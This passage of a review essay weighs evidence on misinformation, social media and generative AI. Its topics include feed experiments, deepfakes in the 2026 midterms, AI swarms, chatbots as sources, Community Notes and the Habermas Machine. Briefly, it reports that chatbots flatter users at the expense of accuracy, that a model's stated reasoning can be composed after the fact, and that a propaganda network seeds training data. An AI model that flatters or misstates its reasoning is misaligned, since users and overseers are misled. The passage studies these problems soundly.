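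On this account, people are more often too stubborn than too credulous, and they reject good information, such as the evidence for vaccination, more often than they accept bad information. But in the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that a good argument from a trusted authority almost always moves people in the right direction, though perhaps not far enough. He also told Freethink, in *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, that committed partisans, who had already made up their minds, consume 80–90% of online misinformation.

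Vigilance is only as reliable as the beliefs and loyalties it depends on. Mercier grants that people accept falsehoods that fit a mistaken intuition, such as the idea that the Earth is flat. He also accepts that people judge less reliably now that they hear about distant events from strangers. Someone who trusts the wrong people can weigh every claim carefully and still reject the true ones. The partisans he describes hold their views firmly today, but years of one-sided reading may have helped form those views.

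Defenders of the limited-effects view argue that false beliefs become common because people pick them up from politicians and broadcasters they already trust. Television still dominates news consumption, and Budak and colleagues argue that journalists often carry politicians' false claims to far larger audiences than the claims reach online. In the last year of Donald Trump's first term, cable news channels showed his tweets for a total of 32 hours. Researchers have mostly studied social media instead. In May 2022, Google Scholar listed 578 papers with both "fake news" and "social media" in the title, and seven with "fake news" and "television".

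This is a good reason to study television more, but it does not show that feeds are harmless, because politicians and journalists use them too. If ranking changes what they say, as Clementson argues, some of the falsehoods on television may have begun as attempts to do well online. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that social media could in theory make news producers more sensational.

### Taking untrustworthy sources out of the feed

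Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also tested experimentally whether untrustworthy sources affect what people believe. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election, they removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%. They had preregistered ten outcomes for each platform, including belief in false claims, discernment, polarization and trust in the media, and none changed measurably. The same was true of participants who had previously seen the most untrustworthy content, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

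The experiment is unusually relevant to public epistemics because it measured belief and discernment directly. Co-author Magdalena Wojcieszak interprets the result much as Mercier would. In a statement published by the University of Warsaw, she says that most people take little interest in politics, and that those who do come across such content already hold strong views that may lead them to seek it out.

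Critics have focused on how little the experiment removed. On the University of Technology Sydney's website, misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the study good science but warns against reading too much into it. The average Facebook participant lost about three of the 250 posts they would have seen each day, or about 270 over the whole period. AdNews reports that participants saw an average of 5.6 posts a day from untrustworthy sources without the change and 2.6 with it. This 54% fall is smaller than the 70% fall in the targeted feeds, presumably because people also saw these sources elsewhere on the platform.

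If beliefs come from years of reading and talking, three months with slightly fewer false posts may not undo them. The experiment is also too small to detect slight changes. If half of people believe a claim, a simple comparison of two groups of 8,000 can show a gap of 1.5 percentage points by chance alone. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. A real effect of one point could therefore go undetected, even though one point across Facebook's 231 million US adult accounts would be more than two million accounts.

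Rizoiu's other main objection is to how untrustworthy sources were identified. Meta's partners published only about 300 fact-checks in the US in January 2020. Software then matched their verdicts to other copies of the same claims and labelled some 180 million items that year, but any source that escaped detection counted as trustworthy. The 1.1% therefore includes only content from sources that Meta had caught as repeat offenders. Budak and colleagues note that counting by source can also produce an overestimate, since unreliable outlets publish plenty of accurate stories. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one caused by undetected sources.

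Rizoiu adds that participants had volunteered and that Meta was already using emergency election measures to suppress falsehoods for everyone, so the comparison group was not using the normal version of Facebook. The exposure figures are also six years old. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure "could increase considerably" as a result.

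Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, studied people's ordinary use of social media without altering it. He combined tracking data on what participants did online with repeated surveys of two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the Covid-19 pandemic. He found no statistically significant decline in discernment associated with using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram.

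His statistical method separates two questions that people often confuse. One is whether heavy users are worse than light users at telling true claims from false ones, which could reflect differences in education. The other is whether the same person gets worse at it when they use a platform more than usual. Comparing each person with themselves removes the influence of anything about them that stays constant, but it can miss things that change along with platform use. In a crisis, for instance, people may spend more time on Facebook and also follow the news more closely elsewhere, and what they learn there could hide any harm from Facebook.

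Garrett's study and the Meta experiment have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it unlikely that ordinary use of these platforms was making the average American much worse at recognising false claims around 2020. They provide less evidence about heavy users, or about stories that fact-checkers would never label false.

### True stories that mislead

Such stories are the subject of Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. Duncan Watts is also one of Budak's co-authors. The study asks how much content on Facebook reduced Americans' willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine, and it treats the total impact of a post as the product of two numbers:

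impact = effect on each viewer × number of views

A false story that is five times as persuasive as a true one does less damage overall if the true one has a hundred times the audience. Allen and colleagues estimated persuasiveness from laboratory experiments with 18,725 participants, then used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links. They measured audience size by the number of people on Facebook who had seen each link.

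Posts about vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more harmful per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts, but few people saw the flagged ones. According to *Study*, a report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, flagged content lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Much of the unflagged content came from mainstream outlets, and a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died after being vaccinated was among the most widely seen. The study roughly estimates that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen such content.

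The 2.28-point estimate is less certain than the ratio. Extending the experimental results to all of Facebook assumes that the effect of reading a post carries over to ordinary scrolling and lasts long enough to matter. If the effect fades quickly, both totals are too high, but the ratio may still be about right. The study also measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, and many who hesitate get the vaccine anyway.

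This result supports the limited-effects view on outright falsehoods, whose total effect was tiny, and on the importance of mainstream news. But it undermines the inference that people who see few false stories are not misled. An accurate report of one rare death can leave readers with a badly exaggerated idea of the risk, and removing every source with two strikes would not have removed the *Tribune* article. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, Watts said that earlier research had almost universally overlooked the danger of "merely biased" information.

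### Whether small effects matter

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to the limited-effects view in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*. They reject its two main claims, that misinformation is rare and that it has no causal influence on political or other important behaviour. They argue that, under reasonably inclusive definitions, misinformation is common enough to worry about, and that it does affect important beliefs and behaviour. Part of the dispute is about how to define misinformation. The *Chicago Tribune* story isn't misinformation if the term covers only false claims, but it is if the term includes anything that leaves readers with a false impression. Allen and colleagues' figures show how much the conclusions can depend on the definition.

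The dispute about causes is more substantial. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says misinformation has contributed to vaccine hesitancy and the storming of the US Capitol, among other things. It acknowledges that many single exposures probably do nothing, but argues that even small effects on behaviour matter when spread over a whole population. Misinformation can also act indirectly, by influencing what newspapers cover and what politicians propose, which experiments on individual users would miss. But there is little direct evidence that misinformation changes what people do. In its consensus statement on misinformation, the American Psychological Association (APA, 2024) notes a lack of experiments linking exposure to observable changes in behaviour, and adds that associations over time tend to be small.

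Budak and colleagues agree with these critics more than the papers' titles suggest. They accept that a small percentage of the content on a very large platform can be a lot, and they call the evidence linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest worrying. They differ mainly on the response, which they would focus on heavy users and on the politicians and journalists who amplify falsehoods.

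In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) reply to Ecker and colleagues about causation. They agree that misinformation shapes which false beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism, but argue that this doesn't show that these beliefs make people refuse vaccines. People who already distrust doctors may refuse the vaccine anyway and adopt the story about autism as a reason. In that case, removing the story would leave them just as unwilling, and the distrust would be the problem to address.

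Kim and Kim (2019) surveyed Americans before and after the rumour that Barack Obama was a Muslim began to spread. More people believed it afterwards, almost all of them already inclined to dislike him, but the rumour had no measurable effect on whether people intended to vote for him. This gives some support to the view that the harm to elections is overstated. It is less reassuring about public knowledge, because the rumour did leave more people believing something false.

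## The case that generative AI makes public knowledge worse

Most of the evidence that false content is rare and changes few minds dates from when people had to write the posts and doctor the pictures themselves. With generative AI, both take almost no effort. Critics therefore expect more people to believe fabricated stories. They also worry that fake accounts will make opinions look more popular than they are, and that people will stop trusting genuine recordings.

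### What has become cheap

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, grants that fraud, propaganda and forgery are old but argues that AI has made them cheaper. Someone who once needed a video editor or a voice actor now needs only a prompt. That person can generate thousands of versions of a message, test which one draws the most response, and tailor each to the vocabulary and fears of a small group. Tailoring also makes falsehoods harder to correct, because a rebuttal may never reach the group that saw the claim.

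Ferrara is more worried about fake people and fake conversations than about individual fake items. Many institutions accept things as proof because they used to be difficult to forge, such as a colleague's face and voice. In a case that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, an employee joined a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues and then transferred large sums on their instructions. Criminals had fabricated the meeting from publicly available video and audio.

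Editors have a similar problem with contributors they never meet. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write their copy, and that some legitimate outlets published it. The stories were a tiny part of global news, but the readers of those outlets were not looking for propaganda.

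The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies its articles across hundreds of clumsily designed sites that few people visit. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects training text for language models. If this strategy works, a chatbot could repeat a false story to its users even if nobody had opened the original page.

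### How much synthetic content there is

Political advertising is one area where researchers have measured the use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 US political ads that campaigns and other groups had made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026. The project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reported that spending on such ads had reached $137 million, for 220 ads, by mid-October. After the November midterms, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited the $187 million figure from the fact-checking organisation Poynter, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 election cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

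These are minimum figures, because researchers can list only the ads they recognise. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency, quotes the project as calling its October total "almost certainly" low. Labels don't help much, since *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. But the count includes any ad enhanced with AI, so an honest ad with a generated background counts the same as a fabricated scene. A dollar total also doesn't measure what share of the political content people saw was synthetic.

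Journalists sometimes find synthetic news by checking bylines. In November 2026, Nieman Lab highlighted an investigation by the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn into whether bots were running several local news sites. On one of those sites, the author pages of at least three journalists listed stories they had not written.

Nobody can check the whole web this way, so researchers usually estimate the percentage of AI-written pages by running detection software on a sample. The detector's mistakes can dominate the result. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. The table applies these invented rates to 10,000 articles.

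| | If 2% are AI-written | If 50% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles flagged | 180 | 4,500 |
| Human-written articles flagged | 490 | 250 |
| Share flagged | 6.7% | 47.5% |

When half the articles are synthetic, the detector gets the share nearly right. When only 2% are, it reports more than three times the true figure, and people wrote nearly three-quarters of the articles it flags. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

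true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. But when synthetic content is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result substantially. If the rate is really 4%, the true share is 3.1%, and if it is 6%, the true share is 0.8%. Detector companies measure these rates on particular kinds of text, and the rates could plausibly differ by a point on another kind. A headline percentage without a false-positive rate is therefore close to useless for any part of the web where synthetic content is still uncommon.

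Detectors for images and video can miss AI-generated material. Ferrara notes that they are less reliable after compression, re-encoding or deliberate tampering, and that people can weaken or remove the watermarks some generators add. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had produced the material themselves.

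Even a perfect count of AI-generated content would measure only how the content was made, not whether it is accurate. It would include an accurate match report written by a language model and leave out a story that a human columnist made up.

### Crowds that do not exist

Fabricated scenes in political ads are a familiar worry. Xinhua describes one 2026 ad that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America", and another that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Some viewers may have taken such scenes for real footage and others for cartoons, but spending totals don't measure how many people reacted in each way.

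In a 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues are more concerned with who appears to be speaking. Schroeder's co-authors include Van Bavel, who wrote about the "funhouse mirror" of online opinion, and David Rand, who worked on the study of vaccine content on Facebook. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

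A swarm differs from an ordinary bot network in how much its accounts vary. Platforms usually catch fake accounts by spotting ones that behave too much alike, such as those posting the same text at the same times, but AI agents can each have their own photograph, slang and posting hours. One operator could run thousands of them, place them in different communities and have them like one another's posts, which can push those posts up other people's feeds.

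People reasonably take agreement among independent strangers as evidence, so they can be misled by accounts that only appear independent. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each independent endorsement. Ten endorsements raise the odds to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the reader has heard from only one source, and the odds should be 3 to 2, or 60%. This works even if nothing in the posts is false. If ten accounts each say they no longer trust the election office, fact-checkers have nothing to rate, but readers get a wrong idea of what other people think.

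In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human workers to run a prominent earlier operation of this kind on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of the content it posted there, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite this result. They attribute it partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes, and add that the agency also aimed to spread distrust. But the operation was also limited by reaching mainly a small minority of users, and more accounts would help only if they got into communities that the Russian accounts never reached.

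The article calls its routes to harm "conditional claims", and the activity it documents, such as deepfakes and fabricated news outlets, does not meet its definition of a swarm. It also says that platforms have conflicting incentives to act, because users may leave if they think they are talking to machines, but fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

### Doubting what is true

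Ferrara's paradox is that better fakes may deceive fewer people, because everyone stops believing recordings. He thinks this disbelief could be rational, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe. If the politician did, there is a 10% chance that a video of it surfaces. If not, there is a 0.1% chance that someone makes a convincing fake. A voter who sees such a video should then be 92% sure of the bribe. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 5%, the same voter should be only 18% sure. Real videos have then lost most of their value as evidence, even though no one has been fooled.

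The calculation leaves out where the video came from. A voter who learns that a careful newspaper has authenticated the recording can be much more confident. Ferrara therefore wants cameras and publishers to attach signed records of where material came from, and he expects institutions to rely less on whether material looks real and more on how it reached them. He calls the time and money this takes an "epistemic tax", but his paper is conceptual and does not measure it.

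A guilty person can exploit the doubt by calling real evidence fake, a tactic whose benefit is known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician who was no longer active, except for some in two of the experiments, who watched video instead. Some participants then saw a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version played on uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with politicians who did not respond.

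| False claim of misinformation | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on uncertainty | +0.17 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | +0.21 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

The text effects are substantial for a single short statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either false claim. Blaming opponents even won some sympathy from members of the other party.

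It is unclear how much of this dividend comes from AI, since politicians could call a newspaper story fake long before deepfakes existed. Calling a story misinformation also worked at least as well as simply denying it, but not clearly better, so most of the benefit may come from denial of any kind. The misinformation claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, and they generally left trust in the media unchanged. Some participants apparently believed the story and still supported the politician, which is more a failure of accountability than of knowledge.

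Only the video experiments address deepfakes directly, and their results are reassuring but old. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the second, which also produced the only positive result. Schiff and colleagues suggest growing familiarity as a possible reason, though the second experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was stronger. Convincing AI video has become far easier to make since then, so repeating the experiment now would be a fairly direct test of Ferrara's argument.

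### Whether more supply means more belief

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the supply of falsehoods was never what limited belief in them. Misinformation was already abundant and free, while good journalism often sits behind a paywall. The minority who consume most misinformation could already find as much as they wanted. People's attention is also limited, and they would not have more time to read false posts if there were ten times as many.

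Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that AI's ability to make higher-quality misinformation may not matter much. Photoshop has let people produce convincing fakes for decades, but many propagandists don't bother, because a crude picture or a real one with a false caption works well enough. Reliable outlets can use AI too. If reliable news gets 50 times as much attention as misinformation, a 1% increase in views of reliable news adds as many views as a 50% increase for misinformation. They put the real ratio between 20 and 100.

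They point out that delivering tailored messages to people costs more than writing them. The 2026 ads support this. Spending on the 220 ads counted by mid-October averaged about $620,000 per ad, however little they cost to make, and AI had not made airtime any cheaper.

But the argument from demand is strongest for people who want partisan falsehoods. Someone looking for news of a flood or a candidate wants accurate information and may still get a fabricated picture. The Iranian stories reached ordinary readers this way, without anyone buying an ad. Demand explains even less about swarms, because people don't seek out a false impression of what their neighbours think. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots would pose as people, build relationships with users and then misinform them. Later experiments on persuasion by AI make that possibility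 harder to leave out. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Deepfakes also circulated that year during campaigns in Taiwan, India and Indonesia. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

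The 2026 midterms were a harder test, with better tools and far more money. NPR's conclusion is the title of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans, whose allies made most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses. Democrat James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached much the same conclusion about the vote.

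An election result is weak evidence about the effect of any one kind of ad. A party can lose badly even if its ads won it some votes, and campaigns have most reason to attack opponents who are doing well. Isolating the ads' effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them. The results do count against the more dramatic predictions that cheaply made fakes would outweigh everything else that decides an election. They are much weaker evidence about what the public knows. The rumour about Obama's religion spread without measurably changing how people meant to vote, and the El-Sayed ad could likewise have created false beliefs without changing any votes.

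Experts who spoke to CNA thought the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) had reported the same worry in September, after a deepfake in the Texas race. Election officials share it, according to survey data described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). So far these are expectations, and the one set of experiments that measured trust in the media after false allegations of misinformation generally found no decline.

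Ferrara lists some signs that would show whether the worry is justified. Corrections would take longer to reach the people who saw a false claim, courts and newsrooms would spend more on checking evidence, and public figures would more often dismiss real recordings as fake during major news events. Researchers could compare the number of such dismissals from one election to the next. He also expects people to rely more on authenticated channels for important information, which might leave them better informed than when they trusted whatever looked real.

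## The case that AI can improve public knowledge

Some researchers expect generative AI to leave people better informed. The philosopher Dan Williams made the best-known argument for this in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026). Williams thinks social media moved influence from experts and editors to the general public, and that chatbots are moving it back. Other optimists hope to use software to find statements that people on opposing sides can accept.

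### Why chatbots might favour expert opinion

Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argued that platforms gave an audience to populist views that many people already held and that educated gatekeepers had kept out. Williams doesn't mainly blame ranking algorithms for the state of public debate. If this account is right, a better ranking formula would change little.

Williams argues that chatbots differ from social media because their makers earn money in another way. A social media company profits from a false post if it holds people's attention. An AI company is trying to sell what Williams calls "expert-level intelligence" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*), and misleading answers make that product worse and invite lawsuits. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of law firms, which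 won't pay for a model that misstates case law. Companies therefore have to train models to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and the same models answer the public's questions about vaccines.

The journalist Dylan Matthews reaches a similar view in *Pro-social media*, which calls television and chatbots "converging" media because they give people similar pictures of the world. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American television sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. Chatbots from different companies learn from much the same text, so people who ask a question without much context get much the same answer. In January 2026, after an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, Elon Musk claimed on X that she had tried to run people over. When a user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own company, its answer contradicted Musk's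 claim.

Vox also describes a study of 1.6 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. The two agreed on most requests and strongly disagreed on only a small fraction. This supports Matthews's claim about convergence, but models trained on similar text can also make the same mistakes, so their accuracy needs a separate test.

Chatbots may also be better than experts at changing minds. An expert who corrects a stranger in public can easily sound condescending, and the stranger may find it humiliating to concede. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, and the user can raise one doubt after another. Experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories give this some support.

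The economist Lionel Page expects AI to weaken experts instead. *Power to the laypeople!* (Page, 2026) discusses Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 and often answered critics by citing his credentials. Laypeople can use AI to check such claims. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) adds that citizens could compare what politicians say with the evidence and with what they said before. Page and Williams could both be right, since AI might spread research findings while making it harder for any one expert to rely on status.

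Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. The thesis also depends on people asking chatbots questions. Matthews cites an OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use involved asking for something other than a piece of writing or a finished task. But Vox points out that many people, perhaps most, absorb politics passively from whatever is around them. They could encounter AI mainly as propaganda in their feeds.

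### When everyone consults the same few models

A picture of the world that most people share can still be wrong or incomplete. Matthews recounts that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the newsman Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the American South. Viewers of the three networks largely agreed about the facts, partly because the networks left so much out. Williams accepts that chatbots carry a similar risk, because experts are sometimes wrong and fewer people would hold a different view. Hvylya reports that Williams likens chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for citizens and officials, except that profit-seeking companies run the chatbots.

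Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, use the term epistemic "monoculture" for the danger that sources relying on the same model will share its errors. Suppose three newspapers each get a certain kind of fact wrong one time in ten, independently of one another. All three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If they all rely on one model with the same error rate, they will be wrong together one time in ten, and checking a second paper will not reveal the error.

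Owners can also steer a model on purpose. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, warns that whoever controls a dominant model can choose which of its biases to correct. Roper thinks the average media house has at least some interest in speaking truth to power, but doubts that AI companies have any. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier (2026) expects the companies' incentives to have wider effects than they did with social media, because people will also use these tools to write laws and diagnose diseases.

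Grok is evidence for both sides. In July 2025 an update to its programming led it to call itself "MechaHitler", which shows that an owner can change what a model tells people. Vox takes the episode as a sign that political bias is hard to add without ruining a model's commercial value. But that failure was easy to notice. A slight tilt in how a model describes one company or candidate would be much harder to detect and would drive away few customers.

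### Whether accuracy will go on paying

In June 2026, William Brady, who led the studies of moral outrage on Twitter, and his fellow psychologist Eli Finkel replied to the optimists. *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* argues that advertising will do to chatbots what it did to feeds. OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT's free users early in 2026, and within six weeks the ads were earning at an annual rate of more than $100 million. The company says the ads do not influence answers. Brady and Finkel worry less about advertisers editing answers than about the many small design decisions made by a company that earns more when people stay longer. Models already tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy, and flattery keeps people talking. Brady and Finkel also point out that when chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs, researchers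 had deliberately set them up to challenge users, which a company selling attention would have little reason to do.

Business customers still give companies a reason to make their models accurate rather than flattering. Vox argues that building a model that is accurate at work and flattering at home is possible in principle but difficult in practice. It may be easier than Vox suggests, because summarising case law correctly has little to do with telling a user that his political opponents are fools, and one model can do both. Demand from businesses therefore does more to keep models accurate on checkable facts than to keep their political judgments sound, since clients rarely notice errors in the latter. If Brady and Finkel are right, chatbot versions with ads should become more agreeable than the versions businesses pay for, and researchers could test that.

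Governments can also change companies' financial incentives. In July 2025 a US executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Its stated aim is accuracy, but officials decide which models qualify, so companies that want the contracts have a reason to avoid answers those officials dislike.

### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

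X's Community Notes system relies less on any single source. Users propose notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This selection method is called bridging-based ranking.

The difficulty is that a note can collect a great many votes just by pleasing one side. X's published model deals with this by splitting each rating into parts:

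predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software receives no information about which party a rater supports. It searches for the numbers that best fit all the ratings, which places people who tend to rate notes alike near each other on the viewpoint scale. The model attributes support from one side to the note's slant, and support that viewpoint can't explain to the note's helpfulness. In the basic version of the model, X shows a note if its helpfulness score is about 0.40 or higher.

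In the invented example below, 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 (left) and 20 have a viewpoint of +1 (right). All are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.30.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left raters who find it helpful | 75% | 95% |
| Right raters who find it helpful | 75% | 15% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 75% | 79% |
| Slant | 0 | −0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Note B's predicted rating is 0.30 + 0.25 + (−1 × −0.40) = 0.95 for a left rater and 0.15 for a right rater. Note B would win a simple vote, but X would show only Note A. The example ignores that the real software also pulls its estimates toward zero when a note has few ratings.

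Agreement across viewpoints is not the same as truth. If a note needs that agreement to appear, a correct note about something the right doesn't want to hear would never be shown. The method is therefore weakest on facts that have already become partisan, where corrections may matter most.

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by less than 12% over a post's whole life. Those two figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note, so the obvious remedy is to write notes faster.

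*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. A field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), then compared the two kinds of writer:

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful, so shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median time to reach "helpful" | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

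The AI notes succeeded less often than human notes but also annoyed fewer people. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI notes, because the AI writer submitted them later and they gathered fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The AI writer still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. Presumably a fairly small group of skilled people writes many of the human notes that X shows.

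Later results are better. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which both presents and evaluates the tools, reports that AI writing improved speed and the yield of notes shown on X. It also cites an article in the publication Indicator whose headline attributes half of X's Community Notes to eight AI bots. The worry about relying on a few models therefore applies here too, although human raters still decide which notes X shows. Platforms could also use bridging to rank whole feeds, and researchers have begun testing this in the field.

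### Drafting statements a group can accept

The Habermas Machine uses AI to look for agreement directly. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement through free and equal discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the draft with the best predicted rankings overall, and the first model revised it.

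Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues also found that the successful statements incorporated criticisms from the minority. The AI's lead was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals.

None of this measured whether anyone became better informed. A group can agree on a statement that rests on a false premise, and the model selects drafts by predicted appeal, much as a ranked feed does. The procedure might still help people who overestimate how extreme their opponents are, because they would read a statement those opponents helped write.

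### What a trustworthy AI source would need

Marchal and colleagues, who also work at Google, ask when people would be justified in relying on AI for knowledge. They focus on what they call epistemic AI agents, which work without sustained human input toward goals such as finding things out, and which change what other people can read. They argue that such a system doesn't need to understand truth as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

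To improve public knowledge, an AI system would first need competence that outsiders can check. Beyond answering quiz questions, it has to separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why experts disagree when they do, and recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a loud minority disputes it. It also has to stay current. When its information is updated to include a new pope, for example, it should revise what it tells people about the Catholic Church's positions.

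An AI system's claims should also be open to refutation. The system would supply a record of the evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would make its conclusion false. Such a record is hard to produce because a model's written reasoning can be a plausible story composed after the fact. The record may not help readers much either. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it gave an explanation.

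Finally, they want AI systems to have what they call epistemic virtue, which means avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of their knowledge and revising their conclusions when the evidence changes. Current models tend to be overconfident. These virtues can also conflict with pleasing users, since someone who wants a sympathetic account of flat-Earth theory may find corrections pedantic.

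Even a model with all these qualities would depend on its sources. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that reports a fictional story about a company's collapse as news, which other agents then repeat until it seems well supported. Like Ferrara, they therefore propose signed records of where material came from, together with "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections vetted by people and maintained by libraries and universities. However, governments or companies could use the signed records for surveillance.

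### Where the four views part

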